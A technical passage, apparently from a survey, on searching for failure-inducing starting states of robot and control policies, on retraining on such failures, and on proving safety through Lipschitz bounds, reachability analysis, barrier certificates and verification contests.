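*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) looks for the boundary where the success rate passes through 50%, rather than for the worst start. The worst start may be of little use to an operator deciding which objects a robot may handle, because it is often a case that everyone expected to be hard, such as a heavy, slippery object. Eight parameters describe the scene, including the object's mass, size and friction, the number of obstacles, and the error in the robot's joint positions.

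The first stage uses Latin hypercube sampling to spread 10,000 runs evenly over the parameters for the Franka Panda, an arm with a two-fingered gripper. This method cuts each continuous range into equal slices and draws once from each. Kim then divides each range into ten parts and finds the parts with success rates between 30% and 70%. The second stage does another 10,000 runs where these parts overlap. Both stages, plus 10,000 runs on a second arm, took less than 14 hours in total on one graphics card.

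The controller follows a script, so the map isn't evidence about learned policies, but a tester could map a learned policy in the same way. Friction turned out to matter most. Kim fits a formula for the friction μ at which an object of mass m kilograms has an even chance of success:

μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m).

For an object of 0.1 kilograms this gives 0.43. For 1 kilogram it gives 0.82, although Kim reports 0.62. An operator who used 0.62 would accept objects that, according to the formula, the robot drops or misses more than half the time. The formula also averages over the other six parameters, so it can't guarantee a 50% success rate for any particular scene.

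It isn't clear that the second stage was better than more even sampling. Kim's risk model improved from 0.754 to 0.780 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of failures from successes. But the second model also had twice as much data, and Kim didn't compare the second stage with 10,000 more runs from the first. Kim reports that 31.1% of the second stage covered the boundary zone, less than the roughly 40% expected from even sampling inside the narrowed ranges.

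### When a policy fails everywhere

Kim also tested seven vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. The 68 test scenes differed in lighting, clutter, objects, and object placement. All seven models failed in every scene, while a scripted controller succeeded in all 68. One model, a version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, had just scored 97.65% on LIBERO, a standard set of tasks in a different simulator.

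The models failed even in the 20 of the 68 scenes that had standard lighting, ordinary objects and central placement. We can't learn anything by searching for difficult starts if the policy also fails from easy ones. Kim concludes that good results on academic benchmarks don't predict readiness for industry, but a mismatch between the models and the test set-up is a more likely explanation for the failures.

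Kim argues that the scripted controller's success rules out a fault in the set-up, but that controller doesn't need to interpret camera images, so its success can't rule out a problem with them. GR00T trained on two camera views, but the simulator Kim describes supplies a single captured image. The software also has to convert each model's output into arm movements of the right size. An error in that conversion could cause missed grasps, which accounted for all 68 of the model's failures. Kim says in one place that the two tests used the same environment and camera, and in another that the objects, materials and layouts differed.

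The zero can therefore have several causes, and the experiment doesn't separate them. Replaying recorded demonstrations from LIBERO in the second simulator would be a good check. If the recorded movements succeed but the model doesn't, the problem is probably in the images.

Changes within one simulator are easier to interpret. Kim cites LIBERO-PRO, a test where models that had scored above 90% fell to almost zero after changes to object placement, the initial state, the surroundings or the wording of the instruction. LIBERO-PRO attributes the drop to memorised layouts and action sequences. Such a model may reach for where the cup stood in training even when the cup is somewhere else, and a worst-start search over placements would quickly find this failure.

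Kim's overall grade is a poor guide to these results because it combines success with speed, collisions and other measures. GR00T completed no tasks but still got 49 out of 100, since it avoided collisions and ended its attempts quickly. The scripted controller, which never failed, got 76.

### A flawed policy, a faulty test or a hopeless start

Three checks help tell these apart. The tester should first run the policy from ordinary starts in exactly the same set-up. If it fails there, the set-up needs attention before any search. Next, the tester can run other controllers from the bad start, because a single success proves that the start is winnable. Finally, the tester can change details of the simulation that shouldn't matter, such as the time step, or repeat the run on hardware.

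| Finding | Policy from easier starts | Another controller from the bad start | Check beyond the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiZero's errors | beats the references | weaker references do better on about 90% | unnecessary, since the game is the task |
| Overcooked placements | scores about 400 | retrained policies score far more | unnecessary, since the game is the task |
| Altered USB plugs | succeeds 96% of the time in simulation | retrained policies usually succeed | fails on a real arm |
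| Altered bottle and screwdriver | succeeds 80% to 90% of the time on a real arm | none reported | fails on a real arm |
| Vision-language-action models in Kim's scenes | always fails | scripted controller succeeds | none reported |

The first three findings are clear policy flaws. The bottle and screwdriver failures are physically real but may not be policy flaws, because a two-fingered gripper may have no good way to hold those shapes. A person could settle this by steering the arm through a few grasps.

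Kim's tests of other arms probably included hopeless starts. The UR3e, a small arm with a reach of 0.5 metres, succeeded in only 9.6% of runs. The centre of its workspace was about 0.5 metres from its base, so many objects must have been at or beyond the limit of its reach. A search over those placements would mostly find objects that the arm can't reach. The tester should remove the unreachable placements from the admissible set before drawing conclusions about the controller.

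A simulator can also hide failures. In Kim's tests, the UR5e, an arm with a suction gripper, never dropped an object in 10,000 runs, while the Franka lost its grip 2,739 times in 20,000. The simulated suction gripper forms a rigid joint with anything it touches, so it could not drop an object of any weight, though Kim describes the result as an advantage of suction. An adversary that looks for drops will therefore find none, however many starting states it tries. Replacing the joint with one that breaks under a realistic load would show how often the arm would really lose its grip.

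### Whether failures cluster, transfer and lie within training

In Kim's map, failures fill a broad, connected region of low friction and high mass. The football archive instead has high-regret starts in every part of the pitch. Neighbouring cells mostly have similar values, and regret tends to be highest where the ball is close to the opponent's goal. But MAP-Elites keeps the worst start found in each cell, so its results would be spread over the pitch even if failures were common in one area and extremely rare elsewhere. To find out how much of a cell is dangerous, the tester has to draw new random starts inside it.

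Whether a failure transfers depends partly on how the tester found it. The maze agents shared failures across architectures. In Kim's tests, two quite different arms both had success rates below 40% with objects heavier than about 0.9 kilograms, but heavy objects are harder to lift, so the overlap may reflect the task more than a shared flaw. The football search tends to miss shared failures because it keeps starts where a reference does better than TiZero, and a mistake that TiZero and all the references share gives an estimated regret of zero. A tester who wants to find shared mistakes should therefore also search on cost, then check by hand whether the worst starts are winnable.

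Most of these failures probably lie outside the training distribution. The plug policies had trained on the original plug, and Wang and Liu deliberately avoided placements that were common in the policy's own play. The football starts put 20 players almost anywhere on the pitch, which seldom happens in real matches. But TiZero did well from random positions that were just as artificial, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain its errors. Samvelyan and colleagues attribute its weaknesses to overfitting, both to the settings it trained in and to the opponents it faced. Measuring how close each bad start is to positions from complete matches would show how much these weaknesses matter in normal play. The clearest failures within an ordinary distribution are the rare ones of the simulated car and humanoid, because that search drew its candidates from the distribution itself.

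### Training on the starts that the search found

The obvious use for a bad start is to train on it. Goel and colleagues did this for the USB plug. They trained one copy of the position-based policy on the first altered shape and another copy on the second, each together with the original plug. A third policy, which uses a 3D scan of the scene, trained on five altered shapes at once. These are the success rates in simulation:

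| Policy | Altered shapes, before | Altered shapes, after | Original plug, before | Original plug, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position-based, first shape | 25.0% | 87.8% | 96% | 87.5% |
| Position-based, second shape | 45.0% | 93.8% | 96% | 96.0% |
| Scan-based, five shapes | 31.3% | 81.3% | 86% | 87.3% |

The gains on the altered shapes are large, but in the first row performance on the original plug fell by 8.5 percentage points, although Goel and colleagues conclude that it was preserved. Their evaluations use 128 trials, so the fall is about two and a half standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance. That policy does better overall only if at least 12 of every 100 plugs it handles have the altered shape.

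The improvement carried over to the real arm without further training. Success on the first altered plug rose from 22.5% to 90%, and on the second from 55% to 82.5%. On the original plug, the two retrained policies succeeded 85% and 95% of the time, compared with 90% before. With 40 trials each, these last differences are two successes in either direction and could easily be chance.

All of these tests used the shapes the policies had trained on. Goel and colleagues don't report how the policy trained on the first shape handles the second, or how either policy handles a shape new to both. The policies may have learned to cope with misshapen plugs in general, or only with the ones they trained on. Testing them on a few altered shapes kept out of training would show which.

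Retraining can also fail at the outset, because reinforcement learning needs some successful runs to learn from and a policy that earns no reward from a bad start has none. Wang and Liu therefore first use supervised learning to make the policy act in the altered kitchen roughly as it did in the original one. The policy can then usually make some soup, and ordinary reinforcement learning continues from a mixture of original and altered starts.

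If the first stage copies the old behaviour too exactly, the policy will learn to ignore the new objects, so Wang and Liu soften the old action probabilities. A policy network gives each action a score z, and the probability of the action is proportional to e^(z/T), where T is normally 1. With scores of 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2%. Setting T to 2 changes them to 67%, 24% and 9%, which keeps the order the same but lets the policy change its choices more easily. A second term keeps the policy close to its old behaviour in the original kitchen.

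On one layout, retraining raised the scores under attack from 5 to 196, still about half of what the original policies scored from the standard start. Wang and Liu report that the training also improved performance in the original kitchen. Sagar and colleagues improved a robot policy with much less data by fine-tuning it on the weaknesses from their search. Samvelyan and colleagues leave retraining to future work, so nobody yet knows whether learning to avoid the errors in the archive would weaken TiZero in ordinary matches.

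### Why the search has to start again

Retraining changes the closed-loop system. The old search maximised J(x₀, π), but the worst case is now the maximum of J(x₀, π′), where π′ is the new policy. A low J at the old worst start places no upper limit on that maximum, because J may have increased at any other start.

Retraining the braking car on one failure can introduce another. The original policy brakes at 4 metres per second squared once the queue is 30 metres away. Suppose a search finds that the car crashes when it starts 60 metres away at 20 metres per second. Training on this start produces a policy that brakes earlier but more gently, at 3.5 metres per second squared from 60 metres. The car now stops in 57.1 metres, 2.9 metres short of the queue. But a car that starts 30 metres away at 15 metres per second needs 32.1 metres to stop under the new policy, so it hits the queue at 3.9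 metres per second. The original policy stopped safely from that start. A tester who reran only the old counterexample would miss the new failure and approve the policy.

The old counterexamples are also a biased sample, since the search selected them because the old policy failed on them. Suppose two policies each fail from 1% of starts, and their failures are unrelated. The second policy will succeed on about 99% of the first one's counterexamples, although it is no safer overall. Almost any change to the policy should therefore improve its results on the old failures. Real failures are usually related, as in the mazes, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. A useful control is a second copy of the policy that trains for just as long on ordinary starts only. If it does nearly as well on the old counterexamples, training on them contributed little.

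A new search should use the same admissible set, method and budget as the old one, so that the two worst costs are comparable. The old counterexamples are worth keeping, because rerunning them takes little time and shows whether a known fault has returned. They also make good initial points for the new search if the tester adds random ones. A search started only from the old failures would concentrate on the region that training has just repaired. For the car, the new failure is at half the distance and a lower speed, so small changes to the old counterexample wouldn't reach it.

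The Battleship experiment trained a new adversary after each round, but with too few games to show whether the policy was improving. Goel and colleagues report no new search against their retrained plug policies. A search on one object takes at most a few hours, so looking for new shapes that defeat those policies would be quick. It would show whether each round of training makes failures harder to find or just moves them to different shapes.

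## What follows when the search finds nothing

Suppose the tester searches the retrained policy again and finds no failure. The highest cost found is a lower bound on the worst cost in the admissible set, and more searching can only raise it. To show that the policy is safe, the tester needs an upper bound on the cost across all admissible starts. Rollouts alone can't provide one, because they give no information about the starts between those tested. The rule of three limits how often failures occur, but not how bad the worst one is.

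A tool that searches for violations can miss them and wrongly report "safe". SobolBox, an entrant in a yearly contest for software that proves properties of neural networks, samples inputs, improves the most promising ones, and reports "safe" if the outputs it has computed rule out a violation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that SobolBox gave that verdict on 795 of 1,080 questions about sentence classifiers. Another tool, α,β-CROWN, found violations in 647 of those questions and proved the other 433 safe, so at least 362 of SobolBox's "safe" verdicts were wrong.

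A failure is much easier to establish, because one start that fails when the tester replays it proves that a failure exists in the simulator. The only difficulty comes at the edge of the requirement, where rounding matters. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a requirement on one kind of hardware but not on another. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter rule, under which a counterexample that falls short of a violation by up to 0.0001 still earns points but doesn't refute another tool's proof.

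In the 2026 benchmark on adaptive cruise control, one tool proved the system safe in 34 of the 50 questions and another reported violations in 17, so they disagreed on at least one. The disagreement probably involved a borderline failure, since neither tool lost points for a wrong answer. A tester can avoid such disputes by reporting only failures with a clear margin.

### Four explanations for an empty result

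| Explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The search is too weak | Plant a failure and see whether the search finds it |
| The admissible set is too narrow | Widen the set until failures appear |
| The cost measures the wrong thing | Score a rollout that is obviously bad |
| There is no failure | Compute an upper bound on the worst cost |

To check the search, the tester can plant a failure by altering the policy so that it doesn't brake from one small region of starts, then run the same search with the same budget. The region should be as small as the smallest failure that matters. For a learned adversary, Ahuja's comparison with uniform starts is another quick check, though it detects only the weakest adversaries.

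A standard search can miss every planted failure. One benchmark in the 2026 contest has 60 questions, some with counterexamples that its designers hid from ordinary gradient search. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, while SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that begins with a gradient search, found none. The benchmark's networks have thousands of inputs and aren't control policies, so a search over a few starting-state coordinates should do better, but the tester has to check.

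Widening the set of starting states shows how close the policy is to failing. If the original braking car starts at least 30 metres away at no more than 15 metres per second, a search correctly finds nothing. Raising the maximum speed to 15.5 metres per second produces the first collision. Reporting only the empty search would leave out how small this margin is.

The tester can check the cost function by switching off the brakes and confirming that the score gets worse. If it doesn't, either the cost function doesn't measure the failure or the simulator can't represent it, as with the simulated suction gripper that could never drop anything.

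Passing these three checks makes it more likely that there is no failure, but only an upper bound can prove it.

### Turning samples into an upper bound

Samples can give an upper bound if the tester knows how steeply the cost can change. Suppose that for any two admissible starts x and y,

|J(x, π) − J(y, π)| ≤ L·‖x − y‖,

where ‖x − y‖ is the straight-line distance between them. The number L is a Lipschitz constant. A start at distance r from a tested one can cost at most L·r more.

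Suppose a tester divides each axis of a d-dimensional unit cube of starting states into 10 equal parts and runs the policy from the midpoint of every small cube. Each small cube's corners are its furthest points from the midpoint, at a distance of 0.05·√d. If the cost has Lipschitz constant L = 5, the worst cost can exceed the highest measured cost by at most 0.25·√d.

| Coordinates | Runs | Largest unseen excess |
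|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.61 |

Reducing the excess to 0.35 in six dimensions would require dividing each axis into 18 parts. That makes 34 million runs, which would take about 13 months at one run per second. But the grid doesn't have to be equally fine everywhere. If a cost above 1 counts as failure and the midpoint of a cell in the two-dimensional grid has a cost of 0.2, the whole cell is safe, and the tester can use the remaining runs on cells whose midpoints have higher costs.

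For the braking car, the constant comes from the equations. Under the original policy the car stops with s − v²/8 metres to spare, where s is the smaller of the starting distance and 30 metres. Starting a metre closer reduces this margin by at most a metre, and starting 1 metre per second faster reduces it by at most about 5 metres at speeds up to 20. A cell that covers 1 metre of distance and 0.5 metres per second of speed extends half of each from its midpoint, so the margin anywhere in the cell is at most 0.5 + 1.25 = 1.75 metres smaller than at the midpoint. If the margin at the midpoint is larger than that, the car stops in time from every start in the cell.

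The same calculation fails for the impact speed. From 30 metres, raising the starting speed from 15.5 to 15.6 metres per second raises the impact speed from 0.5 to 1.8. The curve steepens without limit as the starting speed falls to just below 15.5, so no finite L exists. The margin also has no finite L if the software checks the distance only ten times a second, because the margin then jumps.

For a long rollout, the tester can bound how much one step stretches a small difference between states and multiply that bound over the steps. The result is valid but often too loose to be useful. In the linear loop with M = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]], one step stretches a difference by a factor of at most 2.12. Over 20 steps the product is 3.3 million, but the true factor is 0.00008 because differences shrink toward zero. Multiplying bounds for the layers of a neural network has the same weakness.

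The steepest slope between sampled starts gives only a lower bound on L. If the search misses a failure because it forms a narrow spike between samples, the samples also miss the spike's steep sides, and the estimate of L is too low.

### Following a whole set of starts

Reachability analysis replaces the single rollout with a set of states that contains every possible rollout:

1. Begin with a set that contains all the admissible starts.
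2. Compute the range of actions the policy could take from the states in the set.
3. Compute a new set that contains every state those actions could lead to.
4. Check whether the new set overlaps the unsafe states, then return to step 2.

If the sets never overlap the unsafe states, no admissible start leads to failure in the time covered. This gives an upper bound without sampling.

The exact sets have complicated shapes, so the software encloses each one in a simpler, larger shape. It must approximate neural networks in a similar way. A common type of artificial neuron outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so its graph bends at zero. If the input lies between −1 and 2, the software can replace the graph with the triangle between the graph and the straight line joining its two ends. The triangle contains every true output and some impossible ones.

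These impossible states accumulate. Suppose the closed loop turns the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 10% at each step, and the tool encloses every result in an upright square. A square turned by 45 degrees needs an upright square √2 times as wide to enclose it. After eight steps, the state has made a full turn and the true set is 0.43 times its original width, but the tool's square is 6.9 times its original width, which is 16 times too wide. The square may overlap the unsafe states even if no rollout comes near them, so an overlap leaves it unknown whether the policy fails.

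The usual remedy is to split the start set and analyse each piece separately. Smaller pieces need less enlargement, partly because more neurons stay on one side of their bend. The number of pieces grows quickly, since halving each of six coordinates gives 64. Even if some pieces remain unresolved, the tester has proved the others safe and can search for failures in a much smaller set.

### Certificates that need only one step

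A barrier certificate avoids following rollouts altogether. It is a function B of the state with three properties:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every admissible start;
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state;
- if B(x) ≤ 0 now, then B ≤ 0 at the next state too.

A rollout starts where B is at most zero, and no step can take it to where B is positive, so it never reaches an unsafe state. The third property concerns a single step from a single state, but it extends the safety guarantee to rollouts of any length. *Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates* (2024) credits the idea to Prajna (2006).

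A Lyapunov function V is similar but also shows that the system settles at the target state. V is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere, and it decreases at every step, so the state can never leave a region where V is below some level.

The linear loop already has a certificate, V(x) = xᵀPx. The loop's cost matrix P satisfies P = I + MᵀPM, so V falls by the squared length of x at each step. V is at most 13.45 on the unit circle and stays below that afterwards. Because V is at least 1.07 times the squared length, the length can never exceed √(13.45/1.07), or about 3.5. The certificate therefore proves that the length stays below 4, but it can't prove that the length stays below 3, even though the true maximum is 2.12.

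For a neural policy, somebody has to find a suitable function. Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, simulated a car with a neural controller from random starts and used linear programming to fit a candidate function to the rollouts. They then checked the candidate's properties with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of formulas. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) turns this into a loop. A network learns a candidate from sampled states, a solver searches for states where the candidate violates a condition, and those states are added to the training data.

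The final check is essential and often the hardest part. A certificate tested only on samples leaves the other states unchecked, as a failed search does. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026), verification with a simple network was fast and reliable for a linear system, succeeded some of the time for a polynomial system, and failed for a third system that was neither linear nor polynomial.

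Failure to find a certificate doesn't show that the policy is unsafe. The condition may fail only at states that can't be reached from any admissible start, or a different function might satisfy it.

### What tools could prove in 2026

The ARCH-COMP contest, which compares falsification tools, also has a category for proving that neural controllers are safe. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers four tools and 12 systems. The controllers are small, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The table gives results for the three tools applied to the most systems.

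| System | State variables | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | proved, 33 s | proved, 58 min | no proof |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | 1 s | no proof | proved, 67 s | proved, 14 min |
| Double pendulum, second controller | 4 | 0.4 s | fails | fails | fails |
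| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | fails | fails | fails |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | proved, 7 min | proved, 2 min | no proof |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | proved, 2 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 8 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | no proof | no proof | no proof |

The number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty. CORA proved the 12-variable quadrotor safe in half a minute, but no tool could handle the four-variable docking task, whose speed limit depends nonlinearly on distance. Simulations of the docking looked stable, but CORA's enclosing set grew without limit, so neither search nor proof has settled that case.

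Splitting the set of starting states made several of the proofs possible. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's starting states into 1,024 pieces and the ordinary navigation controller's into 640. The robust navigation controller, which was trained on sets of states instead of single points, needed only 25, so training can make a policy easier to verify.

The failures were easy to find by comparison. The second pendulum controller fails when all four variables start at their highest permitted values, and so does the airplane, so a tester who tried the corners of the start set would have found both failures.

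Some proofs cover much less than they seem to. JuliaReach proved the quadrotor safe after shrinking the range of each of six starting coordinates from ±0.4 to ±0.004, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. CORA lists a cart that balances a pole as verified, but only after cutting each of four starting ranges to 40% of its original width, which leaves under 3% of the volume. Even the full sets are often narrow. In the cruise control task, the following car's starting speed varies by only 0.2. When relying on a proof, it helps to compare its start set with the one that the search used.

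Sasaki and colleagues report that little changed from 2025, except that JuliaReach became faster. There was more progress in VNN-COMP on cersyve, a benchmark of neural safety certificates for control tasks. Each problem combines the certificate, the policy and the dynamics in one network. The tool must show that, throughout a bounded region, the certified states satisfy the safety constraint and the system can't leave them. The systems have two to six state variables, and the networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Six of the 12 certificates are valid.

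| Tool | Proved valid, 2025 | Found invalid, 2025 | Proved valid, 2026 | Found invalid, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| PyRAT | 2 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| CORA | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| NNV | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

CORA also gave one wrong answer in 2025. The other gaps are questions on which a tool timed out, crashed or gave no verdict. In 2026 the time limits averaged about a minute and a half per question. Vibecheck, a new tool built in two months with an AI coding agent, also solved all 12. SobolBox found every invalid certificate in both years but couldn't prove any of the others valid, because a search can't prove validity.

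Verification tools can be wrong. In the main part of the 2026 contest, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 NeuralSAT answers that were incorrect or lacked a counterexample. A tester should confirm an important proof with a second tool and try both tools on problems with known answers.

### What the proofs assume

Every proof is about equations, and the real system may not follow them. The cruise control proof assumes that the car in front receives one fixed braking command, so it doesn't cover harder braking. Some proofs use learned equations. In VNN-COMP's Lyapunov benchmark, a small network trained to imitate a quadrotor replaces the real dynamics. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 of the benchmark's questions, proving 68 and finding violations in 12, but the proofs don't cover any error in the imitation. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability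 Analysis* (2024), which introduced cersyve, likewise fits a network to the closed-loop motion of a robot dog.

Whether a system is proved safe can depend on when its controller is assumed to react. In the ARCH-COMP systems, most controllers read the state at intervals and hold their action until the next reading. The fourth tool, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously. A single pendulum fails its requirement under that assumption, although the other three tools proved it safe with a reading every 0.05 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues also mention a difference for a system that controls the orientation of a rigid body, but they list immrax's result as a failure in their table and write in their text that it proved the system safe.

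The result depends just as much on the disturbances. One ARCH-COMP system advises a pilot how to avoid another aircraft, and the pilot may respond with several accelerations. For an initial climb rate of −22.5, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the system safe if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but the system fails if the pilot always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer together. Most of the other systems have no disturbance. The unicycle has an error of up to 0.0001 in its acceleration, but JuliaReach treats the error as constant throughout the run, so its proof doesn't cover a varying error.

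The ARCH-COMP controllers also receive the exact state, with no sensor noise or delay. Reachability analysis can allow for bounded sensor errors by enlarging the set of observations in step 2, though this makes a proof harder. To allow for the same errors, a barrier certificate's third condition must hold for every action they could cause.
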